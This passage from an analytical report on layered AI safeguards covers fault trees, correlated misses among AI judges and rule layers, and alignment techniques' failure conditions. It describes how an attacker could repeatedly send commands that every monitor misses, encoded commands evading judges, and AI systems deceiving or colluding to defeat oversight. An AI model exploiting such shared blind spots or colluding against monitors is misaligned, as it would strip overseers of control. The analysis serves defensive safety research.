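  - Reviewer B misses it, through either of these (OR):
    - *C*: the same shared cause
    - *b*: a separate cause

A cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed, which is also the third condition in Halpern's definition of a cause. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {*R*, *C*} and {*R*, *a*, *b*}, so two basic events can be enough for an attempt to leak even though the defence has three safeguards.

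An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event through each safeguard in turn. If the rule comes first, then A, then B, the branches give the first-to-stop credits of 800, 180 and 10. Each branch uses the safeguard's miss rate on the attempts that reach it. For B, that rate is a half (10 of the last 20), rather than its overall miss rate of a tenth.

### The beta factor

The fault tree still needs a probability for the shared cause. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides the failures of similar components into those with a shared cause and those without. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of attempts, then

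- the shared cause has probability β*q*
- each separate cause has probability (1 − β)*q*
- both reviewers miss with probability β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]².

The last formula simply adds the probabilities of the two ways in which both can miss, which is a good approximation when they are small. In the example, *q* is 0.1 and both reviewers miss 50 of 1,000 attempts. This gives a beta of about 0.47, so the shared cause has probability 0.047 and each separate cause 0.053. The rule's misses happen to be independent of the reviewers', so the cut sets have these probabilities:

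- {*R*, *C*}: 0.2 × 0.047 ≈ 0.0094
- {*R*, *a*, *b*}: 0.2 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.0006

Together they give 10 leaks per 1,000, and the shared cause is involved in about 9.4 of them.

For duplicated hardware such as sensors and valves, engineers usually assume a beta of about 1% to 10%. A beta of 10% for the reviewers would predict 3.6 leaks, about a third of the true number.

The multiplication argument can do worse when beta is lower. If two sensors each fail with a probability of 0.001 and have a beta of 10%, they fail together with a probability of about 0.0001, 100 times the product of their failure rates. The reviewers' joint miss rate is only five times the product of their individual miss rates. Sensors fail so rarely that they would almost never fail together by coincidence, so even a small shared cause accounts for most of their joint failures.

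The model also predicts how much another reviewer would help. If a third reviewer had the same miss rate and the same shared cause, leaks would fall only from 10 to about 9.5, because the shared cause would defeat all three. Halving the rule's miss rate would prevent ten times as many leaks as adding the third reviewer.

This prediction assumes that the shared cause always defeats every reviewer, which the example's table cannot confirm. Suppose instead that a fifth of the attempts are hard, and that each reviewer independently misses half of the hard ones and catches all the rest. Each reviewer still misses 100 attempts in 1,000, including 50 that both miss. But a third reviewer would catch half of those 50, and leaks would fall from 10 to 5. Anyone considering a third reviewer should therefore test it on the attempts that the first two both missed, since a beta calculated from two reviewers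 is little help in predicting what a third would catch.

### Three measures of importance

Engineers use importance measures to decide which events in a fault tree deserve attention. Let *P* be the probability of the top event, *P*₁ its probability if a given basic event were certain, and *P*₀ its probability if that event were impossible. Three common measures are:

- Birnbaum importance: *P*₁ − *P*₀
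- Fussell-Vesely importance: (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*
- Risk achievement worth: *P*₁ / *P*

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if the event were certain. In the example, *P* is 0.010.

| Basic event | *P*₁ | *P*₀ | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
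| Rule misses | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 5 |
| Shared cause | 0.200 | 0.0006 | 0.199 | 94% | 20 |
| Separate cause, either reviewer | 0.020 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 6% | 2 |

Removing a safeguard has the same effect on leaks as making it miss everything, so risk achievement worth leads directly to marginal contribution:

marginal contribution = *P*₁ − *P* = *P* × (risk achievement worth − 1).

For the rule, this is 0.010 × 4, or 40 leaks per 1,000 attempts. For a reviewer, it is 0.010 × 1, or 10. For the shared cause, it is 0.010 × 19, or 190, which is how many extra leaks removing both reviewers at once would cause.

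Because risk achievement worth is a ratio, it can make a safeguard look important when almost no risk remains. An independent safeguard that misses a fifth of attempts always has a value of 5, however good the others are. If the other two were so good that only one attempt in a million leaked past all three, the first safeguard would still have a value of 5, but removing it would add only four leaks per million attempts.

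Birnbaum importance compares a safeguard that misses everything with a perfect one, much as the two constant substitutions did for BARBICAN's arbitrator. It is therefore an upper limit on what any safeguard in that position could contribute. A safeguard's actual contribution is its Birnbaum importance multiplied by the probability that it does not miss, which for the rule is 0.050 × 0.8 = 0.040.

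Fussell-Vesely importance measures the effect of improving a safeguard rather than removing it. The rule scores 100% because leaks happen only when it misses, so a perfect rule would prevent them all. A perfect reviewer would do the same, so the measure cannot rank whole safeguards when any one of them could stop every attempt. It is much better at ranking the causes of misses. Fixing all of reviewer A's separate faults would prevent about 0.6 leaks per 1,000 attempts, while fixing the fault that A shares with B would prevent 9.4. A developer who can afford only one repair should fix the shared fault, even though the rule looks most important when safeguards are removed one at a time.

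### Risk models for AI systems

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to AI as a whole. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm, use standard scales to place each risk in a band, and record their assumptions. A report card then combines the estimates.

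*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more traditional form of probabilistic modelling. Analysts use fault trees and event trees to map how a failure could happen, then assign a probability to each step. The result might be the annual probability of a specific failure, which a company or regulator can compare with the risk it has decided to accept.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also discuss Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The example with hard and easy attempts is a small Bayesian network because an attempt's difficulty changes both reviewers' chances of missing it. Analysts can update a network as red-team results and incident reports come in. But large networks need a lot of computation and many probabilities, and experts struggle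 to provide well-calibrated ones. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on the best method.

These models estimate how much harm an AI system might cause. Finding a safeguard's marginal contribution would require estimating the harm with and without it, and a coarse output could hide the difference. For example, if each band on a report card covered a factor of ten, removing a reviewer could double the leaks without changing the band.

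### Missing branches

A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. Even at fuel depots, where engineers know the equipment well, Chambers and Pearson found studies that omitted initiating events known from experience to be among the most important. To find such events, the 2009 guidance recommends that analysts repeatedly ask how the hazardous event could happen. They leave all safeguards out of the diagram while doing this, so that they don't consider only the causes that existing safeguards already address.

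The problem is worse for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how their systems might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error. Even the safeguards may be hard to list. BARBICAN's documentation left out one of the gateway's checks, so a fault tree based on it would have been wrong from the start.

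Missing a route to failure can distort some results more than others. Suppose the analyst has missed a route that none of the three safeguards covers, and that 10 of every 1,000 harmful attempts take it. The true number of leaks is then about 20 rather than 10. The rule's risk achievement worth is 3 rather than 5, and its Fussell-Vesely importance is 50% rather than 100%. But its marginal contribution is still about 40, because those 10 attempts leak with or without the rule. This is a good reason to report differences in leaks as well as ratios.

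The estimate of marginal contribution is less robust when the branch missing from the tree is a backup. If another check would have stopped half of the attempts that only the rule catches in the tree, the rule's true marginal contribution is 20, half the tree's estimate.

### Guessed probabilities

Many of the numbers in these analyses are guesses. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*, examined seven studies of fuel tanks in detail and found that most used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer who did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. They also warn that when two sources give the same figure, one may have copied it from the other.

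An analyst can find out whether a guess matters with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different values. Only one of the seven studies included one, and it varied a single input. In the invented example, the guess about beta matters a great deal:

| Beta | Leaks per 1,000 attempts | Marginal contribution of the rule | Marginal contribution of each reviewer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
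| 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| 0.47 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Each reviewer contributes more than the rule only when beta is below about 0.12. The usual hardware values are all below that, so an analyst who borrowed one would rank the safeguards in the wrong order, even with the correct miss rate for every safeguard.

Choosing a cautious value doesn't solve this problem. Chambers and Pearson recommend conservative figures when evidence is poor, which makes sense for deciding whether a fuel tank is safe enough. But the most conservative beta is 1, which implies that removing either reviewer would cause no extra leaks.

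The calculation is useful even with uncertain inputs because it shows which number is most worth measuring. Here, that number is the share of attempts that both reviewers miss. The developer can estimate it by recording both reviewers' verdicts on the same attempts. Testing each reviewer separately would not be enough to estimate it, however many attempts were tested.

### Failures that are not random

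Perneger describes the holes in the Swiss-cheese model as opening and closing at random, and notes that the model emphasizes chance over deliberate action. This fits a valve that sometimes sticks, but a fixed rule gives the same result for the same command every time. Its miss rate of 0.2 is the share it misses in a particular set of attempts, so the same rule could have a different rate on another set.

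An attacker can choose which attempts to make. One who discovers a type of command that both reviewers always miss can send only that type, so the shared cause is present in every attempt. Leaks then rise from 10 to 200 per 1,000, as in the table of importance measures, provided that the rule catches this type of command as often as any other. An attacker who finds a command that all three safeguards miss can repeat it and succeed every time.

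*P*₁ is more useful against an attacker than *P* because it depends only on what the other safeguards would do if the event happened, not on how likely the event was in the test. Fussell-Vesely importance, by contrast, is low for a shared fault that rarely mattered in the test, even if an attacker could trigger that fault at will.

Safeguards can also fail together without an attacker. Reason writes that many accidents in complex systems happen because operators disable safeguards while pursuing a goal that seems sensible at the time. At Chernobyl, the cooling system was already off when the operators removed the reactor's remaining defences. A software team in a hurry might likewise use one setting to turn off the rule and both reviewers.

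That setting belongs in the fault tree as a basic event, and it is a minimal cut set by itself. If the safeguards were off for one attempt in 1,000, leaks would rise only from 10 to about 11 per 1,000 attempts, so the setting would account for about 9% of the risk. But its risk achievement worth would be about 91, by far the highest in the tree. The multiplication argument omits this event because it covers only how well each safeguard works when it is on.

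## How often safeguards miss the same failures

In the invented example, a developer needs to know how many attempts both reviewers miss before deciding whether the rule or a reviewer contributes more. Software engineers began measuring such shared failures in the 1980s, using programs that different people had written for the same task. Researchers have since measured shared failures among AI reviewers.

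### Measuring the overlap

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two safeguards and *p*₁₂ their joint miss rate. The simplest measure of overlap is the ratio of *p*₁₂ to *p*₁ × *p*₂, which is 5 for the invented reviewers. This ratio depends on how many easy attempts the test contains, so adding another 1,000 attempts that both reviewers catch would double it to 10.

The correlation coefficient phi is less sensitive to such padding:

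φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Phi is 0 for independent safeguards, positive if they tend to miss the same attempts, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For the reviewers, phi is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. The extra easy attempts would raise it only to 0.47. Phi between the rule and each reviewer is 0.

Phi can reach 1 only if two safeguards have the same miss rate. Otherwise, the worse one must miss some attempts that the better one catches. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible phi is

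√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))].

The highest possible phi is 0.67 for the rule and a reviewer, but only 0.13 for a blocklist that misses 86% of attempts and a reviewer that misses 10%. For the second pair, a phi of 0.1 would mean that the blocklist misses 96% of what the reviewer misses, even though 0.1 looks negligible.

Dividing phi by its maximum corrects for this. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) uses an equivalent measure, (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₁*p*₂). It is 0 if the safeguards' misses are independent and 1 if the worse safeguard misses everything the better one misses. The paper is about encryption that combines two ways of agreeing on a secret key, so that an attacker has to break both.

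Alotaibi and colleagues also prove that adding a second layer divides the failure rate by at most 1 + *a*/*c*, where *c* is the probability of a shared cause of failure and *a* is the probability that the first layer fails separately. The proof assumes that all the causes are independent. In the fault tree for the reviewers, the shared cause had a probability of 0.047 and each separate cause had a probability of 0.053. Even a second reviewer with no faults of its own could therefore cut misses by a factor of at most about 2.1.

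### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer wins. The case for it was a multiplication argument, since its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put this assumption to the test. (Leveson is the engineer who later criticized the Swiss-cheese model.)

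Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

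Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer worked with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot to test for 180. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities, so the overlap didn't come from shared teaching at one of them.

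The experiment showed that the programs did not fail independently, but extra versions were still useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson wrote only that reliability may be lower than it would be if versions failed independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work.

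In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is smaller than in 1986, but it also depends on how often the programs fail, so it isn't good evidence that AI agents are more independent than students. Redundancy again reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, groups of three failed 131 times, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.

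Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, the document describing what every agent had to build. But Knight and Leveson, who had given their students the same specification, thought it was sound because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. If Ron and colleagues are right, AI reviewers that apply the same written policy could miss the same failures even if their models have nothing else in common.

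### Attempts that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered a general explanation in 1985. Imagine all the programs that different teams might have written for a task, and let θ(*x*), the difficulty of input *x*, be the share of those programs that would fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Two programs from separate teams fail independently on any given input, so they both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

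E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the result of the multiplication argument. The second term is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The example with hard and easy attempts fits this model. A fifth of attempts are hard, and each reviewer misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Average difficulty is 0.1 and its variance is 0.04, so the reviewers both miss the same 5% of attempts (0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05). Although neither reviewer influences the other, a miss by A means the attempt was hard, which raises B's chance of missing it from 10% to 50%.

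A few hard inputs can account for nearly all joint failures. In an example that Littlewood and colleagues invented, all programs get the same 99% of inputs right, and the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 3 in 100,000 inputs, but in the example they both fail on 370.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams build by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both fail is

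E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two safeguards of different kinds can miss fewer attempts together than they would if their misses were independent. In the invented example, the rule misses a fifth of the hard attempts and a fifth of the easy ones, so its covariance with each reviewer is zero. Another rule might miss a quarter of the easy attempts and none of the hard ones. It would miss 200 attempts in 1,000, the same as the first rule, but nothing would leak because the reviewers miss only hard attempts. The best safeguard to pair with a reviewer is therefore one that catches the kinds of attempts the reviewer tends to miss, and a safeguard's overall miss rate may be a poor guide to that.

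These models explain why overlap is common, but they can't predict it for a particular pair of safeguards. They describe averages over all the versions that teams might have built, and estimating the difficulty of even one input would require many versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system.

### Four AI judges and a rule layer

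Yang measured this for safeguards on AI agents, using GPT-5.5, three of Anthropic's Claude models, and a layer of fixed rules. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). They both missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected if their misses were independent. Their phi is 0.43, almost the same as for the invented reviewers. The rules missed 75 harmful actions, 7 of which Opus also missed (1.3% of all 560), compared with 8 expected under independence.

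In those figures, a referral to a human ("review") counts as a catch. If it counts as a miss, phi ranges from 0.33 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the four pairs pairing the rules with a judge.

Yang also expresses each combination as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent safeguards would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the geometric mean of the real safeguards' miss rates:

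*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*),

where *P* is the joint miss rate of the whole combination and *g* is the geometric mean. For the invented reviewers, *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.1) ≈ 1.3, so the two are worth 1.3 independent layers. The rule and one reviewer are worth 2, and all three safeguards are worth 2.2.

If safeguards overlap completely, *n* is 1 when their miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. A rule and a reviewer with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1 would score 1.18 even if the rule missed everything that the reviewer missed. Yang's crude blocklist, paired with a judge, would score at least 1.83 however much they overlapped, so its actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 give little information about their overlap. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result. With "review" counted as a miss, this minimum was 1.17 or less for pairs of judges and for pairs of the rules and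 a judge.

| Combination in Yang's study | Missed by all, if "review" is a catch | Equivalent layers | Missed by all, if "review" is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
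| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

If "review" counts as a miss, all four judges missed the same 19 harmful actions, while the rules combined with any one judge missed 7 to 14. If "review" counts as a catch, all four judges missed the same 5, while the rules combined with a single Claude model missed 7 to 10. Which combination misses fewer therefore depends on whether a competent person handles the actions referred for review.

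The number of equivalent layers measures how independent the safeguards are, not how accurate they are, so many attempts can leak even when it is high. Yang's harmful actions came from three collections. The rules missed about 6% of the actions in the first two, but 53% of the 87 in the third. Those 87 mostly involved cloud services and other areas that the rules did not cover. Pairing a judge with rules that miss this many would still let through about half of the harmful actions that the judge missed alone.

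The evidence that judges miss the same failures is strong, but the evidence that the rules' misses are independent of the judges' is weaker. The rules come from Yang's project, which had tuned them on the first collection and patched them after finding misses in the second. Yang found almost the same overlap in the second collection with the unpatched rules, so the patches don't explain the result. But the third collection is too small to show whether the two kinds of pair differ. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

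Yang also tried to show directly that the rules and each judge miss actions independently, but could not. The test used the odds ratio, which is a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed divided by its odds of missing one that they caught. Yang decided in advance to accept independence if the 90% confidence interval lay between 0.5 and 2. With "review" counted as a catch, none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met this standard, and the interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four passed a looser test, a phi coefficient below 0.3, but so did a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped, so Yang rejected that test.

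Estimating how often safeguards miss the same failures gets harder as the safeguards improve, because joint misses become too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

### A better rule layer with no fewer leaks

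Yang's results also explain why the pack of cloud rules made the rule layer more accurate but added nothing to a panel of judges. On the third collection, counting "review" as a catch, the pack caught 17 more harmful actions, but each of the four judges had already caught all 17. The rules still missed every action that was hard for the judges, so the correlation between the rules and each judge went up.

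The same thing can happen in the invented example. The rule misses 160 easy attempts and 40 hard ones. If its developers fix all the easy misses, its miss rate falls from 20% to 4%, but there are still 10 leaks because the reviewers were already catching every easy attempt. The rule's phi with each reviewer rises from 0 to 0.27, even though the defence is no worse. Reducing phi is therefore a poor goal in itself. To reduce leaks, the developers should work on the attempts that the other safeguards also miss.

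*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the same trade-off for separately written programs. In the model, debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

Even without the pack, the rules added more to the judges than another judge did. Yang added the rule layer to each of the four possible panels of three judges and, counting "review" as a miss, found that it stopped 86 actions that the panels had missed. Adding the remaining judge to each panel stopped 22. (An action that several panels missed counts once for each.)

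### Whether asking a human counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 was the judge that answered "review" 47 times, while the others did so between 2 and 17 times. These are the five conclusions that changed when Yang counted those answers as misses rather than catches:

- GPT-5.5's own miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, so it went from being the most accurate judge to being an ordinary one.
- Its phi with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33.
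- On the second collection, the rules with a judge significantly outperformed a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons, up from 6.
- The number of actions that a fourth judge added to the panels, with "review" counted as a catch, fell from 21 to 13 once Yang removed GPT-5.5's referrals.
- GPT-5.5 had seemed noticeably more independent of the Claude models than they were of one another, but this advantage halved.

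Yang calls these reversals, but that is too strong for the last two, because the fourth judge still added something and the advantage did not disappear. In every case, though, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. If nobody acts on the referrals, a judge could answer "review" every time and get a perfect score without stopping anything.

### Shared difficulty or a shared flaw

The judges might miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any reviewer to catch, or because the judges share a specific weakness. As in the invented example, adding another reviewer helps much more in the first case.

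Yang tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how hard each action was for a given pair of judges, using the share of the other safeguards that missed it. Difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses when measured with the other two judges, but only 32% when the rule layer was added. Counting "review" as a miss raised these figures to 62% and 48%. Yang concluded that the data could not identify the true share of excess joint misses explained by difficulty.

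A larger panel of judges would not necessarily solve this problem. If all the judges share a blind spot, the actions they miss because of it will look hard, and the analysis will count a shared flaw as difficulty. The measure of difficulty would have to include people or tools without that blind spot. The rule layer is one such tool, but it contributes little because its misses are weak evidence of what judges find hard.

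Yang also tested one specific weakness, failure to catch disguised commands such as encoded text. Pairs of judges both missed disguised actions less often than other actions, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The result is weak because each pair jointly missed at most three commands hidden by encoding or indirect wording.

### Errors shared across language models

The pattern in Yang's judges also appears in other models. Yang reports that Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when models from different companies both get an answer wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. Such agreement suggests that the errors have a common source, but it does not give the joint miss rate, which is how often two reviewers are both wrong on the same attempt. The joint miss rate is what matters for safeguards, because a reviewer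 can be wrong about a harmful attempt only by letting it through, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The average phi between judges was 0.39. The study converts this into a number of effective votes,

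*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)φ],

where *n* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At this level of correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Effective votes apply to panels that pool their verdicts, and they are not the same as multiplication-equivalent layers. When any one reviewer can block an attempt, the attempt gets through only if all of them miss it. A developer with that kind of defence should look first at the 51 items (5% of the test) that every reviewer missed.

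Using reviewers from different companies seems to help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, used 21 judges and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, which is still far from independence. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found no clear benefit. With "review" counted as a miss, pairs that included the DeepSeek judge came to between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. The studies may differ because some of the judges in *SynthAVE* apparently differed only in their prompts, while Yang compared different models.

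A developer who relies on two different models also has to check which models are answering. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responded instead, and in 36 of those batches the only sign was the model name that Yang had logged for each call. A silent substitution could leave one model acting as two supposedly separate reviewers.

More capable models may also overlap more in what they miss. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capability rises, and that a model judging others favours those that resemble it, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes. This calls for caution, but it doesn't justify keeping weaker reviewers. Suppose that better models halve each invented reviewer's miss rate to 5% and raise their phi to 0.6. Their joint miss rate still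 falls from 5% to 3.1%, though proportionally less than their individual miss rates.

The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or prompt. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026) studied seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. According to Yang, all fifteen pairs that the study could measure had a positive phi, between 0.30 and 0.75. Most of the defences were not AI judges, but all depended on the same underlying model, so defences that use different mechanisms can still fail together if they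 share a component.

Miss rates seem to change more easily than overlap. When Yang repeated the tests with other versions of the Claude models, Claude Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 with "review" counted as a catch, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 76. With "review" counted as a miss, pairs of judges still provided 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers, and the rules with a judge still provided about 2. An old measurement of overlap may therefore be more useful than an old measurement of accuracy, but a developer who changes models should repeat both.

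### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Testers can count the misses of an AI reviewer, but they can't easily count how often a way of training AI fails to prevent a catastrophe. Dung and Mai therefore compared seven alignment techniques by argument. For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's cost, such as weaker performance.
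- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
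- **Generalisation:** a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

The first three techniques train a model using ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or a supervisor weaker than the model ("weak-to-strong"). In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. A "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

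| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | safe | fails | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails |
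| Representation engineering | safe | safe | fails | safe | safe | safe | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
| Iterated amplification | fails | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | fails |

("Fails" here means that the condition could make the technique fail, not that it certainly would.)

The table shows that the three cheapest training methods could fail under nearly the same conditions, so Dung and Mai warn against relying on them alone. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only listed condition that threatens both. They also consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure conditions, though both are expensive.

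Dung and Mai's own discussion casts doubt on some of these ratings. They write that the AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but their table rates the technique as safe from both. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four failure conditions rather than two, and the case for it is much weaker. They also list capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the discussion but mark it as unclear in the table. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and their lists as incomplete.

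A more basic objection is that sharing a failure condition is different from failing together. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the table roughly shows which conditions are difficult for each technique, but not how likely each condition is or how often the technique fails under it. Two techniques that each fail a tenth of the time under the same condition might still rarely fail together. Two techniques with no shared conditions in the table could also fail together for a reason that nobody listed.

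The cost condition also differs from the others because it concerns whether anyone will use the technique, not whether it works. If no company builds a Scientist AI, there is one less layer of defence, but that does not make the remaining layers more likely to miss the same attempts. The cost column helps predict which defences will exist, but it should not count as evidence of overlap.

Dung and Mai's broad warning about the three methods that need few extra resources still holds despite these objections, because all three start from similar pretrained models and depend on feedback from people or other AIs. The comparison is less informative about a complete defence, because it leaves out monitoring and other controls that can limit harm when alignment fails. Dung and Mai consider those controls promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

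## Estimating the failures that every safeguard missed

Yang could measure joint misses because the test actions, unlike live traffic, were already labeled. Suppose the invented example were a month of live traffic, and checks on each action stopped at the first catch. The log wouldn't show which catches were redundant, because later safeguards wouldn't check an action that an earlier one had stopped. It would also have no entry for the 10 leaks. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as before, the leaks would be somewhere among 10 million actions that went through.

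A developer who investigates only the actions that safeguards stopped will measure a catch rate of 100%, whether the safeguards missed 10 harmful attempts or 10,000.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy to confirm prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* notes that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, confirming only positive results makes a test seem better at detecting disease, and worse at identifying healthy people, than it is.

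Checking stopped and passed actions in different ways also causes bias. In one study of lung scans, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard confirming test, and researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. A developer does something similar if its analysts examine every stopped action but assume that a passed action was harmless unless someone reports damage. The analysts can then miss damage that is found only months later, in old logs.

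### Recording every verdict

Parallel recording shows which catches were redundant, but it uses extra computing power. It doesn't reveal the leaks, because all three safeguards let them through, as they do almost every harmless action. A "stop" verdict also doesn't prove that an action was harmful. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4% used earlier, reviewer A would stop 40,000 harmless actions along with the 900 harmful ones it catches. Someone has to separate the false alarms from the real catches before counting how often the safeguards agree.

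### Planting known harmful attempts

Testers who plant a harmful attempt know the right answer, so they can count the attempts that every safeguard misses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) applies this method to AI reviewers of scientific papers by planting errors in manuscripts. One error changes a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold but leaves the original figure in the results. Another reverses a statement that the researchers trained and tested their model on separate data.

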